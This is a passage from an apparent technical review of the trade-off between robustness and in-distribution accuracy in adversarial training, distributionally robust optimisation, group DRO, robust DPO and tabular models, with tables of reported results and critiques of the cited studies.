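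The best Euclidean radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, yet most of the corruptions move an image a distance of 2 to 13. Training with such a small radius can still help because an adversary, unlike a corruption, chooses the most harmful direction. Kireev and colleagues suggest that moving the decision boundary farther from an image in the worst direction also moves it farther away in typical directions, as earlier work had argued for Gaussian noise.

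A linear classifier shows how large this effect can be. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the part of a random change that is perpendicular to the decision boundary is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1/55, of the change's total length. Random noise of length 5.5 therefore moves an image about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary, the same distance as an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an average length of 5.3. Neural networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes the best radius of 0.1 much less surprising.

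Training on noisy images has a weakness that adversarial training avoids. In high dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise barely varies. If each pixel gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, nearly every noisy image lies about 2.8 from the original. A network that trains only on such images can do well at that distance and worse at shorter ones. Kireev and colleagues found that the loss of such a network was lowest close to the noise level used in training and higher for both cleaner and noisier images. This network scored 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training, which searches the whole ball for the worst change, did not show the problem. Adding noise to only half of the training images also largely fixed it and gave 85.0%, although the test corruptions include noise.

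The argument about random directions does not cover fog or low contrast, which change all of an image's pixels in a coordinated way. One plausible reason adversarial training hurts accuracy on these shifts is that it teaches a model to ignore faint features, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Lower contrast makes every feature fainter, so more of them may become too faint for the model to use.

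Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline at larger radii to falling ID accuracy, since a network that misclassifies more clean images will usually misclassify more corrupted ones. This can only be part of the reason, because as the radius grew from 2/255 to 12/255, the ResNet-18 of Sridhar and colleagues lost 5.3 points of accuracy on clean images but 12.6 on corrupted ones. Fog and low contrast explain some of the difference. In the table above, these two of the 15 corruptions account for almost 30% of the fall in the average between radii of 0.1 and 1.

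Sridhar and colleagues propose another cause. Many units in a network pass on positive values and block negative ones. At larger training radii, the average value entering the last of these units was closer to zero, so a corruption could more easily switch a unit on or off. They observed this pattern across networks but did not test whether it causes the errors.

### Transfer to new tasks

Adversarial training can also produce features that are useful for other tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained networks on ImageNet at ten radii, including zero, and adapted them to 12 other image datasets. In the simplest version, they froze each network and trained only a new last layer on the new task. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on three of the datasets, with a Euclidean limit. (ImageNet images have many more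 pixels than CIFAR-10 images, so a given radius is a smaller change per pixel.)

| Radius | ImageNet (ID) | CIFAR-100 | Aircraft models | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 57.9% | 37.3% | 48.4% |
| 0.1 | 74.8% | 65.6% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 77.1% | 41.8% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 79.4% | 39.3% | 37.1% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 78.2% | 37.7% | 31.0% |

At a radius of 3, the network's accuracy was 13 points lower on ImageNet and more than 21 points higher on CIFAR-100. The same radius lowered accuracy on bird species by 11 points, and the best radius for that task was about 0.1.

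Salman and colleagues think the best radius depends on how much fine detail a task requires. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so after enlargement they contain no fine detail for a robust network to miss. To test this explanation, the researchers shrank the images in all the datasets to that size and enlarged them again. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, the best radius for ResNet-50 then rose from 0.03 to 1. Robust training raised accuracy on these blurred images from 54.0% to 70.2%, compared with a gain of less than half a point on the original images.

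Robust features help most when the rest of the network cannot adapt, and most of their benefit disappeared when the whole network was retrained for the new task. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 86.2% to 89.2% with the best robust network, but on the other 11 datasets the change was between −0.2 and +1.4 points.

At a fixed training radius, networks with higher ID accuracy still tend to transfer better. Among six types of network, all trained at a radius of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10 after full retraining, with an $R^2$ of 0.97. Changing the radius for a single network, however, raises one accuracy while lowering the other.

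Every network was trained on labelled examples of the new task before the test, so these results don't measure OOD accuracy in the usual sense. They show that lower ID accuracy doesn't always mean worse features, but a model can't be retrained before an unexpected shift.

### How adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

Adversarial training can make a model depend more on spurious features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains this using a linear regression with two kinds of feature. Core features determine the label, apart from noise. Spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information about the label once those are known, so ordinary training with unlimited data gives them no weight.

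As in the regression of Javanmard and colleagues, the worst attack increases the model's absolute error by $\varepsilon$ times the size of the weights. That size is the weights' Euclidean length if the adversary's limit is on the Euclidean size of the change, and the sum of their absolute values if the limit applies to each feature separately.

Suppose there is one core feature with variance 1, and the label equals this feature plus noise with standard deviation 0.5. The spurious feature equals the core feature plus separate noise of the same size. One model predicts the label from the core feature alone, and the other from the average of the two features. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the expected squared errors are:

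| Situation | Core feature alone | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (ID) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Attack with a Euclidean limit | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Attack with a limit on each feature | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Limit on each feature, spurious feature three times as large | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| No attack, spurious feature unrelated to the label | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Under a Euclidean limit, the adversary must divide its change between the two features. Splitting a weight of 1 into two halves reduces the Euclidean length of the weights to 0.71, so robust training favors the model that uses both features. Under a limit on each feature, the adversary can change both features by the full amount, and the sum of the weights is still 1. Robust training then favors the core feature. But if the spurious feature varies on a scale three times as large, it needs only a third of the weight to have the same effect on the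 prediction. The sum drops to 0.67, and robust training again favors using both features.

In the last row, the spurious feature is no longer linked to the label, and the model that uses it has more than three times the error of the other model.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. When the attack was limited in Euclidean distance, the model relied more on the spurious features as the radius grew. When the change to each feature was limited separately, this happened only if the spurious features had a larger scale. These findings are consistent with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training removes weak features that an adversary can easily reverse. A large, distinctive background is hard to change with a small attack, so a robustly trained model can still benefit from using it.

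### Tests with misleading backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way, using 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Half were trained with a Euclidean limit on input changes and half with a per-pixel limit. Each half included ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained at five radii.

One test used ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds. In one version the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other from an image of a random class. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a network relies on the background. This drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained with a Euclidean limit on input changes, but in only five of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit. For ResNet-50 at a Euclidean radius of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its starting value, compared with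 9.7% for the ordinary network.

They also trained a new last layer on Waterbirds for each network. The accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the wrong one was larger than with ordinary training for all ten networks trained with a Euclidean limit, and for six of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit. In both tests, the gaps tended to grow with the radius. This is good evidence for the theory under a Euclidean limit. Under the per-pixel limit, which most work on adversarial training uses, the counts are close to what chance would produce.

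A third test added noise either to the object or to its surroundings and compared how much each lowered accuracy. Networks trained with a larger Euclidean radius were less sensitive to noise on the object, relative to noise on the surroundings. With a per-pixel limit, this happened on a dataset with ten broad classes but not on one with all thousand ImageNet classes. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that backgrounds differ less between a thousand narrow classes than between ten broad ones, which would give the spurious features a smaller scale.

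A spurious feature can raise robust accuracy. In one experiment, CIFAR-10 images were tinted slightly red or green, depending on the class. The more reliably the tint matched the class in training, the more accurate the network was on tinted test images, and this gain was up to four times as large under attack. A network can therefore have high robust accuracy on the training distribution while relying heavily on a cue that could disappear after deployment.

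### Natural shifts on ImageNet

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary training with adversarial training, using a per-pixel limit of 4/255 for the latter, on a wider range of networks and shifts. The table gives accuracy after ordinary and then adversarial training for an older convolutional network (ResNet-50), a newer one (ConvNeXt-B) and a transformer (ViT-B).

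| Test set | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 75.9% → 66.1% | 83.8% → 77.1% | 75.8% → 73.4% |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 17.9% → 9.1% | 26.3% → 16.5% | 13.2% → 12.7% |
| ImageNet-V (difficult viewpoints) | 12.5% → 7.5% | 19.9% → 11.5% | 13.3% → 9.4% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 35.4% → 40.3% | 51.3% → 56.8% | 32.8% → 50.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | 7.4% → 13.2% | 21.5% → 23.6% | 10.9% → 22.2% |

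Adversarial training reduced accuracy when the scene or viewpoint changed and improved it when the style changed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to adversarially trained networks relying more on shape, which is preserved when a photograph becomes a painting but changes when the camera moves. In a separate test, they removed fine detail from the images and found that these networks kept more of their accuracy than standard networks, which fits this explanation.

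Adversarial training lowered ID accuracy but raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, where no adversary had chosen the shift. ResNet-50 lost 9.8 points of ID accuracy and gained 4.9 on ImageNet-R, ConvNeXt-B lost 6.7 and gained 5.5, and ViT-B lost 2.4 and gained almost 18. ViT-B was also the only one of the three to improve on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the corruption test. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacks act as extra training data for this kind of transformer, which overfits more easily because it has fewer built-in assumptions about images.

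The best radius seems to be larger for changes in style than for corruptions. The networks that Kireev and colleagues tuned for corrupted ImageNet-100 images gained nothing on ImageNet-R (accuracy stayed at 33.2%) and at most 1.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet. Liu and colleagues found clear gains on both datasets at a radius of 4/255, but their two convolutional networks did worse on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. The studies used different networks and classes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

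Liu and colleagues' figures also weaken one piece of evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues found that it lowered ObjectNet accuracy by a larger proportion than ImageNet accuracy, and concluded that it makes networks rely more on backgrounds. But less accurate networks with ordinary training show the same pattern. An adversarially trained ResNet-101 scored 70.4% on ImageNet and 11.8% on ObjectNet, while VGG16, an older network with ordinary training, scored 71.4% and 12.5%. The robust network does about as well on ObjectNet as its ID accuracy predicts, so greater reliance on backgrounds isn't needed to explain its low score. ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, which makes it a less direct test of reliance on backgrounds than ImageNet-9.

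More training data can improve accuracy under these shifts without lowering ID accuracy. After pretraining on a larger set of 14 million images, ConvNeXt-B with ordinary training reached 85.8% on ImageNet, 62.0% on ImageNet-R and 30.5% on ObjectNet, better than either version in the table. Models trained on billions of images may gain less from adversarial training than these networks, which date from 2023 or earlier.

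## Training against reweighted data and subpopulation shifts

Uncertainty sets that only reweight the data suit shifts in which examples that were rare in training, such as photographs of waterbirds on land, become common. Adversarial training instead guards against changes to the inputs.

### Why only the largest losses count

An f-divergence ball contains infinitely many reweightings of the data, but the worst one comes from a search for a single number. Duchi and Namkoong study divergences whose function $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$ for some $k>1$. The worst-case loss in a ball of radius $\rho$ is then

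$$\min_\eta\Big\{(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}\,\big(\mathbb E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\big)^{1/k_*}+\eta\Big\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Here $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which an example's loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. Examples with losses below $\eta$ drop out of the objective, and the rest count for more the further their losses exceed $\eta$.

Suppose the data consist of five equally common examples, and a model's losses on them are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With $k=2$, the adversary chooses the following weights, where 1 is the ordinary weight.

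| Radius ρ | Weights, from lowest loss to highest | Threshold η | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | none | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.47 | 0, 0, 0.83, 1.67, 2.5 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 0.89 | 0, 0, 0, 1.67, 3.33 | 2 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 3 to 4 | 4 |

As the radius $\rho$ grows, the adversary puts weight on fewer examples. Increasing it beyond $\rho=2$ changes nothing, because all the weight is already on the hardest example. A smaller $k$ also enlarges the ball, because very large weights then add less to the divergence.

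Robust training can protect groups in this way without group labels. Duchi and Namkoong show this for estimating a single value for several groups, where the uncertainty set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution. Suppose 90% of people have values around 0 and 10% have values around 10. Ordinary training picks the average, 1. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the robust estimate moves to 5, halfway between the groups. Leaving noise aside, the squared error for the small group falls from 81 to 25, while the average squared error on the training distribution rises from 9 to 25.

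### Why the trade-off can vanish for classification error

The trade-off disappears if the loss simply counts errors. When the uncertainty set contains every subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha$, the adversary can gather all of a classifier's errors into one of them. The worst-case error is therefore

$$\min\Big(1,\;\frac{\text{ID error}}{\alpha}\Big).$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, an ID error of 5% becomes a worst-case error of 25%, and 10% becomes 50%. The classifier with the lowest ID error also has the lowest worst-case error at every $\alpha$, although several classifiers may tie at 100% when $\alpha$ is very small.

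Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the worst-case error over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ID error, unless the worst-case error has reached 100%. For $k=2$, a classifier with ID error $e$ has a worst-case error of $e+\sqrt{2\rho\,e(1-e)}$, capped at 100%. Adversarial training is different because changing the inputs can create new errors, whereas reweighting only makes existing errors count for more.

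In the earlier example with two classifiers, A had the lower ID error, but B was the robust choice for large uncertainty sets. In that example, the adversary could only mix in one shifted distribution, on which A did badly. If the adversary can choose any subpopulation, A's worst-case error is never higher than B's. A trade-off in classification error can therefore occur only if the uncertainty set restricts which examples the adversary can reweight together.

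The surrogate loss, the smooth loss that training uses in place of the error count, can also cause this conflict. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, the Bayes classifier is still among the solutions of robust training with common losses such as cross-entropy. For two classes, any solution that robust training converges to is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises badly misclassified examples more heavily. Real models are more restricted, so the steeper loss gives the hardest examples more influence on the fit, and these may belong to a neglected group or may just have wrong labels.

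### Experiments at different radii

Duchi and Namkoong tested robust training on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, after replacing up to 10% of them with typewritten ones. They trained linear classifiers on features from a neural network, with $k=2$. At $\rho=50$, the uncertainty set includes every subpopulation that makes up at least about 1% of the data. The table gives the error on typewritten digits, first for ERM and then for robust training.

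| Typewritten share of training data | All digits | Digit 9 | Digit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% → 16.8% | 30.1% → 26.0% | 35.6% → 38.4% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% → 10.4% | 22.0% → 17.0% | 21.1% → 14.3% |
| 1% | 6.0% → 5.2% | 10.7% → 5.8% | 8.0% → 8.0% |
| 10% | 2.1% → 0.6% | 3.4% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.4% |

On handwritten digits, robust training raised the error by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. When a tenth of the training data was typewritten, the gain on typewritten digits and the loss on handwritten ones nearly cancelled out over the whole training distribution. Robust training helped least when the training data had no typewritten digits, because reweighting cannot supply missing examples. In that case, it even made performance on digit 6 worse.

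A second test used linear classifiers to recognise 120 dog breeds and counted a prediction as correct if the right breed was among the top five guesses. Robust training raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%. Accuracy on the breeds that ERM handled badly kept improving up to $\rho=10$ and then declined, which Duchi and Namkoong attribute to excessive caution. Average accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, probably because robust training reduced overfitting, so the test is a poor guide to how much average accuracy robust training sacrifices.

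The trade-off was clearer in predictions of violent crime rates in different communities. As $\rho$ rose from 0.001 to 10, the largest errors shrank while the median error slowly grew.

They suggest two ways to choose $\rho$ and $k$. The first sorts the training data into five groups by outcome, holds back a fifth of each group, and picks the setting with the lowest loss on the worst group. The second uses a small extra sample from an unusually difficult subpopulation. In one simulation, 100 examples from a moderately unusual group were enough to choose a setting that worked well on a much more unusual group that never appeared in training, with little loss of average performance. Neither method guarantees good performance on such groups.

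### The data needed to guard against large shifts

Guarding against large shifts can also require much more data. With $n$ examples, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most about

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. At $k=2$ this is $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the excess takes four times as much data. At $k=1.5$ it takes eight times as much, and at $k=1.25$ it takes 32 times as much.

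They also prove that no method can have a faster rate in the hardest cases, where rare examples have high losses. The adversary can make these examples common, but a sample may not contain any of them. The rate depends on $k$, while $\rho$ affects only the constants. The rate describes how hard it is to find the best robust model, which is a separate problem from lower ID accuracy.

### Limiting the adversary to known groups

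Hu and colleagues propose making the adversary reweight whole groups, such as classes or the places where the data came from. All examples in a group then get the same weight. For small radii $\delta$ and a divergence based on squared changes in weight, the worst-case error is

$$R+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_g p_g(R_g-R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the ID error, $R_g$ the error in group $g$ and $p_g$ the group's share of the data. A classifier can now lower its worst-case error by making its errors more equal across groups, even if its ID error rises.

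They compared three kinds of training with linear models, using classes as groups and $\delta=0.5$ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each cell gives the in-distribution error, then the error under the worst allowed change in class proportions.

| Dataset | ERM | Any example reweighted | Only classes reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 15.3% / 30.4% | 15.4% / 30.4% | 18.7% / 19.1% |
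| Letter (printed letters) | 14.3% / 36.6% | 15.2% / 34.7% | 19.3% / 22.5% |
| MNIST | 10.0% / 14.4% | 11.5% / 15.9% | 12.7% / 13.8% |
| Phishing (websites) | 6.1% / 7.6% | 6.4% / 8.2% | 6.0% / 6.5% |
| Satimage (satellite data) | 25.2% / 39.5% | 30.8% / 47.9% | 32.2% / 39.6% |

Training against arbitrary reweightings of the data raised the ID error on all five datasets. By the paper's theorem, it must also have raised the worst-case error it was meant to lower. Training against reweightings of only the classes worked much better, but the results varied by dataset. On Adult, it raised the ID error by 3.4 points and lowered the error under shift by 11.3. On Satimage, it raised the ID error by 7 points without lowering the error under shift, while on Phishing both errors fell slightly.

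### Group DRO in networks that fit all their training data

Group DRO removes the limit on how far the group proportions can change. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for every group. For each training example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network with a step proportional to the group's weight.

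They tested it on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond hair from dark. The rarest CelebA group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The table lists ID accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
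| Standard | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |

With standard regularisation, the networks classified virtually every training example correctly, so their training loss was close to zero in every group. This made them nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO, whatever the group weights. Their errors on rare groups appeared only on new data. On CelebA, the two methods had the same worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, group DRO's was 17 points higher, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the results as similar on both datasets.

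Strong regularisation stops a network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which examples the network gets wrong. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, ERM classified 35.7% of the worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

That group DRO network's ID accuracy was 0.7 points lower than ordinary ERM's, and its worst-group accuracy was 24.6 points higher. Sagawa and colleagues then made training focus more on small groups, which are easier to overfit, by adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. This raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.9 points but lowered ID accuracy by 2.9 points, a much larger loss for each point gained than in the first comparison.

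A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, this gave 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, equal sampling scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling does not adjust for some groups being harder to learn than others of the same size.

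Another remedy is to make performance on the training data a better guide to performance on new data. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, use differentially private training, which caps each example's effect on an update and adds noise. They prove that the stronger the privacy guarantee, the more similarly a network behaves on training data and new data. On CelebA, sampling rare groups more often barely improved accuracy on blond men under ordinary training, but it worked as intended under private training.

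### When the worst case is implausible

A large uncertainty set can lead to training a model for distributions that will never occur. If an adversary can reweight any example, the highest weights may go to mislabelled or meaningless data. In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) point out a related problem early in training, when a high loss may only mean that the network has not learned much yet. They adjust the weights gradually and penalise large departures from the starting weights, which stops one group from receiving all the weight.

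Group DRO can also be too pessimistic. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama language models to label messages between patients and clinicians, using nine types of communication as groups. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard group DRO lowered the three smaller models' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 1.9 points for main labels and 1.6 for detailed ones. One reason they give is that small training batches contain few examples of rare groups, which makes estimates of group difficulty noisy. The weights must also sum to one, so raising one group's weight takes weight from the others.

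The method averages each group's loss over time, raises the weight of groups that remain difficult and never reduces the weight of easy ones. It improved both F1 scores on all four models. The average gain was 1.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 points over standard group DRO. The test messages came from the same source as the training messages, so some of the drop in ID performance under group DRO came from how the algorithm set its weights.

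The shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its size. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to build a set from several known distributions when there are no data from the target. For example, the known distributions might be the daily sales of two shops, one that sells exactly 10 items and another that sells exactly 20, and the target might be the daily sales of a third shop that is about to open.

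- A set of all mixtures, as in group DRO, includes a shop that always sells 20 and one that alternates between 10 and 20, but not one that always sells 15.
- A Wasserstein ball of radius 5 around the average of the two distributions includes all of these shops, as well as less plausible ones, such as a shop that sells 5 on half its days and 15 on the rest.
- The overlap of two Wasserstein balls of radius 5, one around each known shop, contains every pattern between 10 and 20 that averages 15. It excludes a shop that always sells 20.

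The overlap is less pessimistic, but the modeller has to choose a radius for each ball, and with radii below 5 these two balls do not intersect. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of known distributions. Li and colleagues instead learn a set from how the known distributions differ from one another, and one parameter controls how conservative the set is. This set did better than the others in their tests on stock ordering and investment. Its guarantees assume that the target arises in the same way as the known distributions, and this may not hold for a new kind of shop.

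### Preferences in language models

Language models often learn from comparisons in which a person or a scoring model picks the better of two responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, using an earlier version of the model as a reference. Future users' preferences may differ from those in the training data.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, develop two robust versions. KLDPO gives comparison $i$ a weight proportional to

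$$\exp\big((\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\tau\big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is its loss and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss. A smaller $\tau$ concentrates more weight on difficult comparisons, like a larger radius. WDPO approximates a Wasserstein ball by penalising losses that change quickly with the data, and its radius $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. The theory behind this approximation requires the radius to shrink as the data grow, so it does not establish protection against a shift of fixed size.

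One experiment trained small models on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the test preferences towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training ones. Its performance fell sharply as the test preferences moved away, while both robust versions of DPO stayed stable.

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues tried two settings of $\tau$ or $\rho$ for some models. The table gives scores on general benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics and multi-step reasoning.

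| Model and training | Instructions | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, DPO stopped early | 48% | 8% | 35% |
| Llama 1B, KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 53% | 8% | 33% |
| Llama 1B, KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 56% | 8% | 32% |
| Llama 1B, WDPO, ρ = 0.005 | 49% | 9% | 33% |
| Llama 1B, WDPO, ρ = 0.01 | 52% | 9% | 34% |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 62% | 3% | 44% |
| Llama 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 75% | 22% | 36% |
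| Llama 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 72% | 24% | 34% |

Stronger reweighting improved instruction following in the smaller model but slightly reduced it in the larger one. Every robust run scored lower on reasoning than DPO. Two settings are too few to show how performance changes with the radius. These benchmarks also do not measure agreement with the training preferences, so they provide little evidence about any loss of in-distribution accuracy.

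Xu and colleagues also prove that the error in the robust model's parameters shrinks at a rate of at least $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. At the slower rate, halving the error would take 16 times as much data instead of four times. But that rate came from the method of proof. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) fill a gap in the earlier proof and show that both robust versions can achieve the ordinary rate. Their result is compatible with Duchi and Namkoong's lower bounds, which concern the hardest cases, because Sahu and Wells assume that every distribution in the uncertainty set contains sufficiently varied comparisons.

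### Foundation models for tables

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN take a table of labelled examples as input and predict the label of a new row without further training. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) adapt these models with group DRO even when the true groups are unknown. They estimate groups by clustering the model's internal representations within each class. They train only the 8,320 parameters (0.016% of TabPFN's total) that adjust the model's attention to each labelled example when it predicts a new row's label.

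In a simulation where two small groups each made up 5% of the labelled data, only 23% of the attention from a typical row in these groups initially went to examples from its own group. Robust adaptation raised this share to 56%, but lowered it from 97% to 64% for rows from the large groups.

The table compares TabPFN before and after adaptation on five standard datasets and on income data from three US states. Each cell gives mean accuracy across groups, then worst-group accuracy.

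| Data | Original TabPFN | After robust adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five datasets | 73.8% / 47.9% | 79.3% / 72.6% |
| Income, Arizona | 78.2% / 59.9% | 78.8% / 70.4% |
| Income, Massachusetts | 83.0% / 77.0% | 80.0% / 70.9% |
| Income, Michigan | 77.7% / 63.5% | 78.9% / 71.9% |

On the five datasets, training the same parameters with ERM left worst-group accuracy at 47.3%, so the gain came from the robust objective.

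The mean counts every group equally, so it is not ID accuracy. Suppose two groups each make up 45% of the data and two others each make up 5%, and adaptation changes accuracy from 95% to 85% in the large groups and from 35% to 75% in the small ones. The mean across groups rises from 65% to 80%, while ID accuracy falls from 89% to 84%. Each group in these tests contains only one label, so a model could raise its worst-group accuracy partly by predicting the rarer label more often.

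In Massachusetts, where the original model had the highest worst-group accuracy of the three states, adaptation lowered both measures. The estimated groups may not have matched the groups in the test. Kim and colleagues also tried an uncertainty set that combines small changes to the inputs with mixtures of predictions from different parts of the training data. This set reduced the loss of worst-group accuracy in Massachusetts from 6.1 to 4.3 points. When the labelled examples came from one state and the test data from another, it raised average worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 71.9%, while the version with estimated groups raised it to 68.3%.

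## How much accuracy robust training costs in current models

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's ID and robust accuracy but not the ID accuracy of an ordinary network, so readers cannot tell how much robust training lowered ID accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the ID accuracy of 186 image classifiers with that of ordinary networks. The classifiers come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack.

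### The gap on four benchmarks

The gaps below are in percentage points of ID accuracy. An exact match is an ordinary network with the same architecture as the robust one. When no published figure existed for that architecture, Bunzel used a closely related network as a proxy.

| Dataset and radius | Models | Mean ID / robust accuracy | Gap to matched networks | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary model |
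|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% / 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% / 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% / 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% / 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

(Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One caption puts the highest ID accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model at 64%.)

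These averages include models from as early as 2018, so they overstate how much accuracy the best recent models lose. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.7% ID accuracy, about 6 points above the average for all 98. The most robust model has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% ID accuracy, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model but only 1.7 to 2.4 points below the 95.3% to 96.0% that Bunzel lists for ordinary networks of the same family.

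Robust models have improved even faster on ImageNet, where the mean ID accuracy of newly published ones rose from 60.3% in 2020 to 77.4% in 2024. The best ordinary model improved by less than a percentage point over the same period.

The newest model in Bunzel's comparison is from 2024. Huang and colleagues' 2026 network, trained with 50 million synthetic images, does not beat the 2024 record on either measure, but stronger models may exist outside the leaderboard.

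### How the baseline changes the answer

The gap to the best ordinary model is a poor measure of how much robust training reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model is CoCa, with 91.0% accuracy, which learned from images paired with text and differs from most of the robust networks in architecture, size and training data. Bunzel also calculated gaps using only ordinary models labeled as having no extra training data, but CoCa's 91.0% is still the best figure on that list, so the labels are unreliable. Against the median ordinary model, the gap on ImageNet falls from 17.9 to 9.5 points. The median is also a flawed baseline, because the leaderboard includes models that learned from only a few examples, one of them with 38.1% accuracy.

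Matching the architecture is better, but 94 of the 184 matches are proxies. On CIFAR-10, the proxy for the large network WRN-70-16 has 95.34% accuracy, while the smaller WRN-28-10 has a published accuracy of 96.0%. A WRN-70-16 trained without robust training would probably do at least as well as the smaller network, so the proxy makes the accuracy loss from robust training look slightly smaller than it is.

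On CIFAR-100, a proxy seems to have caused a larger error in the opposite direction. Bunzel reports that the most robust network, with 75.13% ID accuracy, is 20.21 points below its match. This implies that the match has 95.34% accuracy, which is exactly the proxy's figure for CIFAR-10. The gap would be 5.6 points if measured against the median CIFAR-100 baseline of 80.75%. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches is more trustworthy, although there are only ten such matches.

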